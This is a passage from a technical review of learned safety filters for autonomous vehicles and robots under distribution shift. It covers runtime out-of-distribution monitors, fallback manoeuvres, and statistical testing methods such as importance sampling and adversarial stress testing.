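| Learned policy without a filter | 65.8% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| SEA-Nav, another learned navigation method | 6.2% | 49.4% | 100% |

SEA-Nav performed almost as well as SAFTER under low shift but failed every run under high shift. Good performance on slightly unfamiliar scenes is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work on very unfamiliar ones.

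SAFTER's filter isn't learned and uses the same formula on every map. Its theorem still doesn't rule out these failures, because it covers only a simplified robot under continuous control. The tested filter updated ten times per second, so at top speed the robot could move 0.2 m between updates. The theorem also leaves out hidden obstacles and errors in how the robot's legs carry out a command. These limitations probably matter more in tight, unfamiliar passages.

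Part of the problem came from a small penalty the policy received during training whenever the filter corrected an action. Without that penalty, the failure rate under high shift fell from 38.6% to 20.6%, although a few more runs timed out. So training a planner to avoid interventions on familiar maps can make it less safe on unfamiliar ones. On a real robot, the standard version of SAFTER reached the goal in 22 of 30 runs on one map and 23 of 30 on another.

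### How little direct evidence there is from driving

Testing a filter on a robot dog among stationary obstacles is a poor substitute for testing it on a car in traffic. Few studies have directly tested learned driving filters in a new city, in new weather or among drivers with different habits. The closest is the comparison of Singapore and Boston by Chakraborty and colleagues, but it tested a monitor on altered recordings, not a filter controlling a car.

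There is more evidence on planners. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained only on Boston scenes had a collision rate of 0.01% in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. Adapting the planner during use lowered the Singapore rates to between 0.06% and 0.47%. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites earlier work in which planners also collided more often when moved to a new city without retraining.

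In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three driving policies trained in one simulated town averaged success rates of 5.8% to 14.3% in four other towns. The policy with the lowest success rate also had the slowest collisions, averaging 5 km/h compared with 11 km/h for the other two. A learned filter could lose accuracy in similar ways, but results for driving policies don't measure by how much.

Suitable test data already exist. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) studies networks that predict how vehicles will move, using one set of recordings that covers different cities, weather conditions and times of day, and another in which certain manoeuvres appear only in the test data. Researchers could evaluate a learned filter on the same splits.

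### Are learned filters still better than nothing, or than a fixed rule?

A filter that makes more mistakes in a new setting may still prevent many collisions there. In the overtaking study, even the worst filter halved the violation rate. *AutoAgent0* (2026) combines learned detectors with a rule-based check of the planned trajectory, and uses a vision-language model to choose a recovery manoeuvre when the check fails. It improved the driving scores of three planners more on unfamiliar routes than on familiar ones, mostly by avoiding collisions. Some of the cars that avoided a collision then stood still because the system found no acceptable way forward. The planners collided more often on unfamiliar routes, which gave the filter more failures to prevent, so the larger gain doesn't show that the filter worked better there.

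The case against fixed rules is weaker. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added a hand-written filter to a learned planner and tested it on *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated routes that pairs each familiar hazard with an unfamiliar version at the same place. The filter's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance. It detected the painted wall because it accepts radar echoes from any solid object, even one the camera network doesn't recognise.

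With the filter, the success rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3% on unfamiliar routes and fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%, on familiar ones. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes, but more cars drove too slowly or ran out of time. The figures without the filter come from a public leaderboard and those with it from the researchers' own runs, so small differences are weak evidence of the filter's effect. The gain of more than ten points on unfamiliar routes is stronger evidence. A stopping distance doesn't depend on what an obstacle looks like, so a fixed rule has an advantage under this kind of shift, as long as some sensor detects the obstacle.

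Neither *AutoAgent0* nor the study by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues compares a fully learned filter with a fixed one on the same unfamiliar roads. Bhave and Khound compared the two on simpler vehicles, and the result depended on the vehicle. For a point that can accelerate in any direction, the best hand-designed barrier accepted 205 of 288 fast starting states and the learned one accepted 187, and neither allowed a collision from a state it had accepted. For the quadrotor, the learned barrier accepted 48 fast starts without a collision. The hand-designed barrier either accepted fewer or, at more permissive settings, allowed collisions from many of those it accepted. A learned filter is therefore most useful where the vehicle's motion is too complicated for a simple formula.

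### When the average improves but the guarantee fails

In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) added a learned filter to an existing driving network. One part of the filter estimates whether the planner would stay safe without correction. Another estimates whether the car could still return to a state from which the planner is safe. If the planner appears unsafe and a return appears possible, the filter adds a learned correction to the planned trajectory.

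The filter was tested in 1,708 simulated scenarios based on real driving logs. They included many rare and hazardous situations but were not designed to test a new city or new weather. Without the filter, the car collided or left the drivable area in 244 scenarios. The filter prevented 117 of these failures and introduced 13 new ones among the 1,464 scenarios that had been safe, so the total fell to 140, or from 14.3% to 8.2% of scenarios. Conventional retraining of the whole planner on the same data prevented almost as many of the original failures but introduced 593 new ones.

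The filter clearly helps on average, but Guan and Li's theorem is stronger, guaranteeing that the car remains safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a state from which the planner is safe or a safe return is possible. The proof assumes that the filter can identify these states exactly, whereas the simulated car used network estimates. The filter intervened when the estimate for the planner's safety fell below 0.3 and the estimate for a safe return was at least 0.1. With exact values, it would never have changed the planner's action in a state from which the planner was safe, so the 13 new failures point to errors in the estimates. In 42 of the 244 originally unsafe scenarios, the filter never intervened. A safe return may have been impossible in some of these, but any that the filter wrongly classified as safe were false-safe errors.

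After a distribution shift, a filter can prevent more collisions than before even though its guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a planner collides in 10 of every 1,000 merges in its home city, and a filter reduces this to 2. Tests there support a guarantee of at most 5 collisions per 1,000 merges. In a new city, the planner alone collides in 30 of every 1,000 merges, and the filter reduces this to 15. The filter now prevents 15 collisions per 1,000 merges, up from 8, but the collision rate is three times the guaranteed maximum.

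The reduction is a good reason to add the filter to a car that will drive in the new city anyway. But an operator deciding whether the car can drive there without a human supervisor needs to know how many collisions remain. So does a designer who wants to let the planner merge into smaller gaps, expecting the filter to correct its mistakes. The bound from the home city gives both of them the wrong answer.

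## Detecting unfamiliar scenes and falling back while driving

If the home-city bound no longer holds in a new city, the car should at least detect that it has left the conditions the bound was based on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs or situations unlike the training data, and a runtime monitor does this during the drive. When the monitor raises an alarm, the filter becomes stricter or switches to a fallback manoeuvre. This helps only if the alarm comes early enough and the fallback is safer than carrying on.

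### What a monitor can observe, and when

A monitor can check whether the camera image or lidar scan looks unusual. One common test uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct familiar inputs and so reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. A monitor can also run several networks trained for the same task and measure how much they disagree. Both the reconstruction error and the disagreement are available almost immediately, before the car acts on the new input.

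Prediction errors take longer to measure, because if a network forecasts another car's path for the next three seconds, the monitor can't calculate the full error until those three seconds have passed. Recent outcomes, such as how often the safety margin shrank more than expected, are more reliable than any single error, but the monitor has to collect them over many steps. The table assumes 0.1 seconds of computing time and 20 control steps per second.

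| Signal | Delay | Distance covered at 30 m/s | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual input | 0.1 s | 3 m | Changes the sensors can't detect, such as black ice |
| Disagreement between networks | 0.1 s | 3 m | Errors that all the networks share |
| Error of a three-second forecast | 3 s | 90 m | Changes that haven't yet affected the forecast |
| Outcomes of the last 32 steps | 1.6 s | 48 m | Dangers that develop faster than that |

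Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alarms. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, built a monitor that uses only the errors of a network predicting other vehicles' paths. In familiar traffic these errors already alternate between a low and a high level, so a single large error means little. The monitor groups the errors into blocks of 50 time steps and measures how far each block's distribution is from the usual one. It then updates a running total,

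W ← max{0, W + D − ζ},

where D is that distance and ζ is a small offset that pulls the total back towards zero in familiar traffic. An alarm follows when W exceeds a threshold b. In the accompanying theorems, the bound on the average delay grows in proportion to b, while the guaranteed average time to a false alarm grows exponentially.

To test the monitor, Guo and Su moved recorded trajectories by about half a metre on average, which raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 m. When set to detect 95% of the altered cases, the monitor also flagged 24% of familiar cases on highways, 31% in mixed urban traffic and 39% in dense traffic in Beijing. The best earlier method flagged 36% to 51% of familiar cases. Even the lowest rate would be a problem on the road, because if one case in 100 is unfamiliar, 10,000 highway cases would produce 95 correct alarms and 2,376 false ones.

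### A one-second delay at 30 m/s

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s comes within sight of an overturned lorry 90 m ahead. The lorry looks unlike anything in the training data, and the filter accepts the planner's decision to hold the car's speed. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m to stop, so an immediate alarm would let it stop 15 m short of the lorry.

If the monitor takes one second to raise the alarm, the car has only 60 m left when it starts to brake. It hits the lorry at √(30² − 2 × 6 × 60), or about 13 m/s (48 km/h). To stop in time, it would need to see the lorry from at least 105 m away.

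The delay also lengthens the required following distance if the filter relies on the monitor to start the proper response. In the earlier RSS example at the same speed, one extra second of response time increased the safe distance from 66 to 118 m. A monitor can therefore keep the proof valid only if the filter counts the detection delay as part of the response time.

### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

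A filter can avoid some of this delay by keeping away from states where its predictions would be unreliable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built such a filter for a robot arm in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. It uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how each action will change it.

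World models can wrongly predict harmless outcomes for situations missing from their training data. In one demonstration, the training data contained no examples of a simulated car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car entered, it generated images of the car jumping to a safe place. A safety critic trained on such predictions would learn to classify entering the area as safe.

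The uncertainty-aware filter works as follows:

1. Five small networks each predict the next latent state as a probability distribution. The uncertainty u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the five. If the networks agree, u is zero even when the outcome is noisy.
2. Conformal prediction sets a limit ε for u, using held-out runs from familiar conditions.
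3. The safety margin becomes min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}, where ℓ is the margin to known failures and κ is a positive constant. Exceeding the uncertainty limit now counts as a failure.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a value function and a fallback policy on this margin, using the HJ recursion. The filter therefore also avoids states from which the robot could no longer escape high uncertainty.
5. In use, the fallback takes over when the planner's action would lead to a low value. If the fallback's own next step would exceed ε, the robot halts.

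In one test, Seo and colleagues used their new filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty and 20% with the new filter. The new filter intervened in 38% of steps and 8% of its runs timed out, compared with 7% and 1% for the filter that ignored uncertainty.

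Researchers then replayed 50 action sequences that had each toppled a real Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the filter that ignored uncertainty and in 8% with the new filter, which accounted for it. This is strong evidence that the method works on real hardware, although the blocks had the same basic arrangement as in training.

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms. With the Jenga settings, at least 90% of new runs in familiar conditions should have no more than a tenth of their steps above the limit. For a car making 20 checks per second, that would allow an average of two false alarms per second. The guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar steps stay below the limit, because the calibration data contain only familiar ones.

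The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar state and that no unknown disturbances appear. A robot arm can often avoid unfamiliar states by not moving towards them, but a fog bank or another driver's swerve can put a car in an unfamiliar state regardless of what the car does.

### ACoFi: adjusting the threshold from recent errors

Another approach lets the filter make small errors and learn from them during the drive. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents one version, called adaptive conformal filtering (ACoFi). ACoFi builds on adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021 for data whose distribution changes over time.

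ACoFi uses a learned safety critic Q and switches between the planner and a learned safe policy. Its threshold includes an allowance q for the critic's overestimates, which it updates at every step:

1. The critic estimates the safety value Q of the chosen action.
2. After the action, the filter computes an updated value R from the new observation. The overestimate is max{Q − R, 0}.
3. The error err_t is 1 if the overestimate was larger than the allowance q_t, and 0 otherwise.
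4. The filter updates its working error rate: α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t). Here α is the target error rate and λ sets the speed of adjustment.
5. The new allowance is the (1 − α_{t+1}) quantile of all past overestimates. The planner keeps control only if the critic's value for its next action exceeds this allowance by a small margin.

In the first experiment, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. If the working rate α_t starts at 0.2, one error lowers it to 0.16, which moves the allowance from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past overestimates. A step without an error instead raises the rate to 0.21 and makes the filter slightly more permissive. Five errors in a row bring the rate to zero, which makes the allowance infinite and forces a switch to the safe policy.

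The theorem limits the average error rate over T steps to

α + (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(λT),

where α₁ is the starting value of α_t. With α₁ = 0.2, this is 0.2 + 17/T. The limit is 21.7% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 100. For the first 20 steps, or one second at 20 steps per second, it is above 100% and therefore rules nothing out.

ACoFi thus guarantees a long-run rate of steps on which the uncertainty allowance is too small, but it does not bound the chance that the next action leads to a collision. A 20% error rate allows 1,000 correct steps followed by 250 wrong ones, possibly all in one dangerous stretch of road.

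ACoFi measures errors against the updated value R, which comes from the same learned value function one step later, rather than against collisions. If the value function rates a dangerous scene as safe on both steps, ACoFi records no error. Huriot and colleagues describe the result as a soft guarantee and do not certify the safe policy.

One test of ACoFi used a simulated car that had to steer around two obstacles using overhead images. The critic had learned from driving at constant speed. In the hardest version, where speed and steering both varied at random, the learned value fell below the required level on an average of 3.4 of about 600 steps per run with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. In a second simulation, with movable obstacles, this happened on 140 of 1,000 steps with a fixed threshold and 20 with ACoFi set to a 10% target. With ACoFi, the car also reached fewer goals, 0.80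 per run instead of 1.16. The learned value function determined which steps counted as violations, so the results don't show how many collisions ACoFi prevented.

### Accumulating evidence against a certificate

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test whether a learned safety proof still fits the system's behaviour. Unlike a CBF, their barrier function B is low in safe states and at least 1 outside the safe set. If the expected value of B does not rise from one step to the next, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most B's starting value.

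The monitor treats each step as a bet against the condition. It starts with an evidence score of M = 1 and updates it by

M_{t+1} = M_t(1 + λ_t δ_{t+1}),

where δ is the latest change in B. The stake λ_t is separate from ACoFi's λ. The monitor chooses it before observing the change, raises it when B has recently been climbing, and never lets it exceed 1/B, which keeps M from becoming negative. An alarm follows when M reaches 1/α. If the barrier condition holds, a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance of this ever happening to α. The monitor is "anytime-valid" because this limit holds however often it checks the score.

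With α = 5%, the score has to reach 20 to raise the alarm. Suppose B starts at 0.04 and rises by 10% at each step. Even with the highest permitted stake, the score also grows by only 10% per step, so it takes 32 steps to reach 20. At 20 steps per second this takes 1.6 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s covers 48 m. B is then 0.84, still below 1. If B had started at 0.06, it would have passed 1 before the score reached 20, and the alarm could have come after the car left the safe set.

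The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that unfamiliar scenes are detected. It applies to each journey separately, so a 5% limit still allows a false alarm on one journey in 20. Keeping the chance of any false alarm over 1,000 journeys below 5% would raise the score required for an alarm from 20 to 20,000, which would delay real alarms.

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands and a constant sideways force. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Stopping the arm when the monitor raised an alarm reduced this to 19, and the monitor raised no alarms in the 30 runs without faults. In some of the remaining failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (just under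 two seconds), before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

This result depended on a threshold that started low and rose during the run, which raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. The arm left the workspace in 40 runs with the standard constant threshold, and in 65 with a threshold that started high to avoid early false alarms. A robot arm can also lock its joints when the alarm sounds, whereas a car at 30 m/s still needs 75 m to stop.

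### Becoming stricter when the planner is unsure

An alarm doesn't have to trigger a complete switch. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) adjust how strict a hand-designed filter is according to how familiar the scene looks to the planner. An autoencoder trained on the planner's own lidar scans provides the confidence score. The filter requires

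h_{t+1} − h_t ≥ −γh_t,

where h is the distance to the track boundary along the best of three braking manoeuvres. At full confidence γ is 0.55, so one step may use up 55% of the remaining margin. At zero confidence it is 0.08, and one step may use up only 8%.

Every setting in this range is safe as long as the filter's assumptions hold, so a wrong confidence score can't invalidate the proof within the ODD. The proof doesn't extend outside the ODD, but a stricter setting may leave enough room for error there.

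The test used simulated small race cars. The planner had trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners and then drove three tracks with much sharper corners, including right-hand ones. The filter assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05 throughout, but the true value was lowered to 0.6 for half the laps. Each method drove 60 laps per condition.

| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Average lap, normal grip | Crashes, low grip | Average lap, low grip |
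|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always strict (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjusted filter was as safe as the strict one and slightly faster than both fixed filters. But on a slippery track it was only half a second per lap faster than the strict filter, and 60 laps without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 5% per lap at 95% confidence.

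The autoencoder also can't detect friction. Its confidence fell at sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and these happened to be where low grip mattered most. On an icy but familiar bend, the lidar scan would look normal and the filter would stay permissive.

### What to fall back to

Once the monitor has raised an alarm, the car needs a manoeuvre that still works in the unfamiliar scene.

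| Fallback | What it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter | Measured distances and speeds, and assumed braking rates | A sensor misses the obstacle, or the road is more slippery than assumed |
| Learned safe policy | Training in similar states | The policy acts unpredictably in a state it rarely met in training |
| Minimal-risk stop | A place to stop and a way to reach it | The stop itself puts the car in danger |

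A learned safe policy can find evasive manoeuvres that a simple rule leaves out, such as a swerve at the limit of grip. But the unfamiliar conditions that triggered the alarm may also affect the policy. In the ensemble study, the fallback may have behaved unpredictably when it took over earlier than in training. Seo and colleagues' halt rule addresses this by also checking the fallback's uncertainty, but the check depends on the same networks.

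The painted-wall test suggests that a rule-based fallback is the better default in an unfamiliar scene. Engineers can also set its braking rate in advance to suit a slippery road. The fallback still needs working sensors, preferably ones that the learned components don't depend on.

A minimal-risk stop brings the car to a standstill where it endangers people least, for example on a hard shoulder. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) explain in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* that this requires preparation. If a delivery drone loses its obstacle detection and simply lands, it may come down in trees or on a road. Their controller therefore keeps a path to a recovery set available at every step, even if this means changing the normal route. The recovery set contains the states in which the vehicle can stay safe using only the measurements that still work.

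For a car, a recovery set could include being stopped on the hard shoulder. The planner would then have to keep the car slow enough and close enough to the shoulder to reach it without the component that might fail. If heavy rain has just disabled a camera-based lane detector, for example, the car can't use it to pull over. In a simulation by Sinha and colleagues, a network that estimated an aircraft's position on a runway failed as soon as rain began, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

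### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping in lane may be the only option if an obstacle blocks the road. But it is a poor response to uncertainty when the car is just beyond the crest of a hill, on a railway crossing or in fast traffic. On an icy bend, hard braking can also use up the grip the car needs for steering.

Even a well-executed stop can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² after a false alarm. A driver 20 m behind at the same speed reacts after one second and also brakes at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 3 m during the reaction time and then by 6 m every second, so the driver hits the automated car after about 3.8 seconds at a relative speed of 6 m/s (22 km/h). If the automated car had braked at 3 m/s² instead, the gap would have shrunk by only 3 m in total. But the automated car would then need 150 m to stop, which is too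 far if the obstacle is real.

An alarm can also be correct but unhelpful. In one simulation by Cao and colleagues, an added disturbance made the barrier certificate invalid but never pushed the system out of its safe set. The monitor still raised an alarm in 47% of runs. A car that stopped each time would have gained nothing and risked being hit from behind.

A graded response makes such alarms less disruptive. On weak evidence, the car could slow from 30 to 25 m/s. This shortens its stopping distance from 75 to 52 m and gives the monitor more time. Stronger evidence could trigger a pull-over, and only an obstacle within braking distance would justify an emergency stop.

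### Does a monitor restore the guarantee?

A monitor can make a learned filter safer in unfamiliar scenes, but it doesn't restore the filter's guarantee there. That guarantee applies only to scenes that resemble the training or calibration data. With a monitor, safety outside those data depends on the detector recognising every dangerous departure in time and on the fallback then working. The detector's threshold also comes from data. Familiar runs can show how often it raises false alarms, but not how often it will miss a kind of scene that nobody has recorded.

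Guo and Su prove a limit on the average detection delay, but only for changes that shift the prediction errors by more than the offset ζ. The theorem does not cover a new danger that leaves those errors unchanged.

A high detection rate can also make a monitor look more effective than it is. Suppose a filter fails in 20% of unfamiliar scenes, and a monitor detects 95% of all unfamiliar scenes and triggers a fallback that always works. If the filter also fails in 20% of the scenes the monitor misses, the overall failure rate drops to 5% × 20% = 1%. But the filter and the monitor may share sensors and training data, so they may fail in the same scenes. In the worst case, the filter fails in every scene the monitor misses, and the overall failure rate is 5%.

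Sinha and colleagues obtain a guarantee for the whole system in a new setting by calibrating the monitor on trial runs from that setting. In their aircraft simulation, calibration took far fewer samples than training the perception network. A company that plans to expand into a snowy city could collect such runs before it carries passengers there, but it can't collect them for a hazard it hasn't thought of.

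## Testing a learned filter before use

Before a learned filter protects passengers, its maker has to estimate how often it will fail, including in conditions missing from the training data. A single score for the whole car isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the filter misses dangers or detects them but has a poor fallback. It also leaves out needless stops that end without a crash.

### Four separate measurements

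Suppose a tester simulates each of 10,000 encounters twice from the same starting conditions, first with the planner alone and then with the filter added. With the planner alone, the car collides in 100 of them.

| Measurement | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False-safe errors | The filter never intervenes in 10 of the 100 dangerous encounters | 10% |
| Unnecessary interventions | The filter intervenes in 300 of the 9,900 harmless encounters | 3% |
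| Success of the fallback once triggered | The car avoids a collision in 81 of 90 dangerous encounters | 90% |
| Collisions of the whole vehicle | 100 without the filter, 22 with it | 78% fewer |

Of the 22 remaining collisions, 10 happen because the filter misses the danger, 9 because the fallback fails, and 3 because of needless braking. Each group needs a different repair, so a tester can't tell what to fix from the total alone. The 10 missed dangers are 10% of the dangerous encounters but only 0.1% of all encounters, and a tester could shrink the second figure just by adding uneventful driving.

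A late intervention can look like a failed fallback. If the filter accepts a dangerous approach for two seconds and then brakes perfectly but too late to prevent a collision, the fault lies in the earlier false-safe error. The tester can separate the two cases by checking whether any manoeuvre could still have prevented the collision when the filter took over.

To identify unnecessary interventions, the tester has to rerun the same encounter with the filter off, which is only possible in a simulator. A rerun may end safely by luck, so repeating it with different behaviour by the other drivers gives a more reliable result.

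### How many tests without a failure?

The formula behind certification by sampling also gives a simple rule for ordinary tests, at the less strict confidence level of 95%. If a filter passes n independent tests in a row, the highest failure rate p still compatible with that record follows from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Showing that a filter fails in at most 1 in 1,000 tests therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure raises the required number of tests to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

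Only encounters in which the planner proposes something dangerous can test for false-safe errors. Testing against a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 such encounters. If they occur once every 1,000 km, collecting them would take 3 million km of ordinary driving.

Test runs also have to be independent, and repeated simulations often aren't. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) ran each planner on 100 random variations of each of 20 scenarios, for a total of 2,000 runs. They used NeuroNCAP, a benchmark that puts a planner on a collision course in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. A planner with no collisions in all 2,000 runs would have a failure rate of at most 0.15% on further variations of the same scenarios. For new scenarios of a similar kind, the sample size is closer to 20, and the limit is about 14%.

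### Fatal crashes and the 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this formula to road deaths. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

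Stricter questions need far more driving, and more frequent events need far less.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than that of human drivers, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

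The second row is so high because estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 events, and at the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles of driving. A much larger fleet would cover that distance sooner, but most of its driving would come after the release that the test was meant to justify. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone and also need methods such as simulation and scenario tests.

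### What happens to the evidence when the model changes

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, but a company will retrain its networks many times in 12.5 years.

Suppose tests show that an old version fails in at most 0.1% of encounters, and the new version would behave exactly as before in 98% of encounters. Additional failures can occur only in the other 2%, so the new version fails in at most 2.1%. An engineer who raises b_lead in an RSS filter can often argue this way, because the change has no effect in encounters where the gap never falls below the new, longer safe distance. Retraining a network, however, changes its output slightly for nearly every input, so hardly any encounter stays identical and the old record no longer gives a strict limit.

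An update can improve a planner's average performance and still make it less safe in some situations. Theocharous and colleagues retrained part of the UniAD planner on dangerous scenes. Its collision rate fell from 33.1% to 23.1% with stationary vehicles but rose from 90.2% to 94.0% in frontal scenarios. In the study by Guan and Li, conventional retraining of a planner caused 593 new failures in scenarios that had been safe. The old tests remain useful if the company repeats them on every new version, which is feasible in a simulator but much harder on the road.

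### Reaching rare failures

Testers can raise the number of dangerous encounters in several ways, but few of these methods yield a failure rate for real traffic.

| Method | Failures it can find | Rate it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | Mostly frequent ones | The rate in traffic, if the traffic model is right and failures aren't too rare |
| Adversarial search | Rare ones, often of a similar type | None |
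| Importance sampling | Rare ones of the kinds the tester makes more frequent | The rate in traffic, if the tester knows how frequent those kinds really are |
| Generated scenes | Those the generator can produce | The rate on the generated set |

An adversarial search adjusts an encounter until the car crashes. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in a commercial planner for self-driving lorries. Another vehicle merged into the lorry's lane, and the researchers added errors to the lorry's measurements of that vehicle's position. The errors along the road had a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance.

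With random errors, the lorry had no collisions in 2,000 runs. The researchers then used adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement learning agent chooses the errors. The agent earns a higher reward for causing a collision and for choosing errors that are likely under the error model. After training, 94.6% of its 300 runs ended in a collision. A second method repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, and 3.1% of its runs ended in a collision.

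The planner was the same throughout, so neither percentage measures how often it would fail in use. Only the random runs put an upper bound on that rate, 0.15% for this manoeuvre and error model. The searches were useful because they produced failures that engineers could examine. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern, while the generative model found more varied and more probable errors.

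### Which crashes count against the car?

A search rewarded for any collision will also find collisions the car couldn't have prevented. Warner and colleagues examined nine collisions from the generative model and classed four as unavoidable, because the lorry would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s². A filter that could have acted earlier might still have prevented some of them.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) used RSS to direct the search. In the simulation, a car approached a pedestrian at a crossing. With the ordinary reward, the search mostly found crashes for which the car was not at fault, such as the pedestrian walking into its side. When the reward was limited to collisions in which the car had broken the RSS rules, the search found crashes such as one where the car failed to stop because of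 sensor errors about the pedestrian.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to lane changes and braking on a simulated motorway. The researchers discarded a collision if the other car had cut in or braked at less than a safe distance. They trained an adversarial driver, then replayed its manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds. Combining the two steps found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversarial driver alone. Each controller's roughly 200 distinct failures fell into about 12 patterns.

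Such rules help engineers find faults, but they exclude crashes that passengers would still suffer, such as those caused by real drivers cutting in too closely. The rules can also hide errors in the filter's own assumptions. If an RSS filter and the search both assume that a leader never brakes harder than 8 m/s², the search will discard crashes behind a leader that brakes at 10 m/s².

A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is low either, because the search may be weak. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) built fast substitutes for two planners by copying each planner's decision network and feeding the copy exact positions instead of camera images. On recorded scenes, the substitutes predicted only 57% and 54% of the collisions that the real planners' trajectories would have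 caused.

The planners also had different weaknesses. Retraining a planner called DiffusionDrive on scenes designed against it lowered its collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, while retraining it on scenes designed against another planner, SparseDrive, lowered the rate by only 6.7 points. Failures found with an old filter may therefore be a poor test of a new one, and the tester should repeat the search after a major change.

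### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more frequent in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of encounter x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. After n simulated encounters, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if encounter i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the weight of each collision.

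Suppose a leader brakes hard in 1 in 10,000 encounters, and the filter fails in 5% of those. The true failure rate is 5 per million encounters, so a random simulation would produce one collision per 200,000 runs on average. The tester instead makes the leader brake hard in half of 10,000 runs. About 250 of these end in a collision, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/10,000, or 5 per million, which matches the true rate.

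This precision applies only to hard braking. The 5,000 runs with gentle braking each have a weight of about 2, so a single collision among them would raise the estimate from 5 to 205 per million. Even if none of them ends in a collision, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of only 600 per million on the failure rate in gentle driving. A tester who oversamples the wrong conditions can therefore get a low estimate for a filter that fails in routine traffic.

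In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine two tests to guard against this. One checks basic skills in predefined situations, both ordinary and dangerous, much like a driving test. The other uses importance sampling in simulated traffic to estimate a crash rate, including crashes the car causes between other road users. They cite research in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

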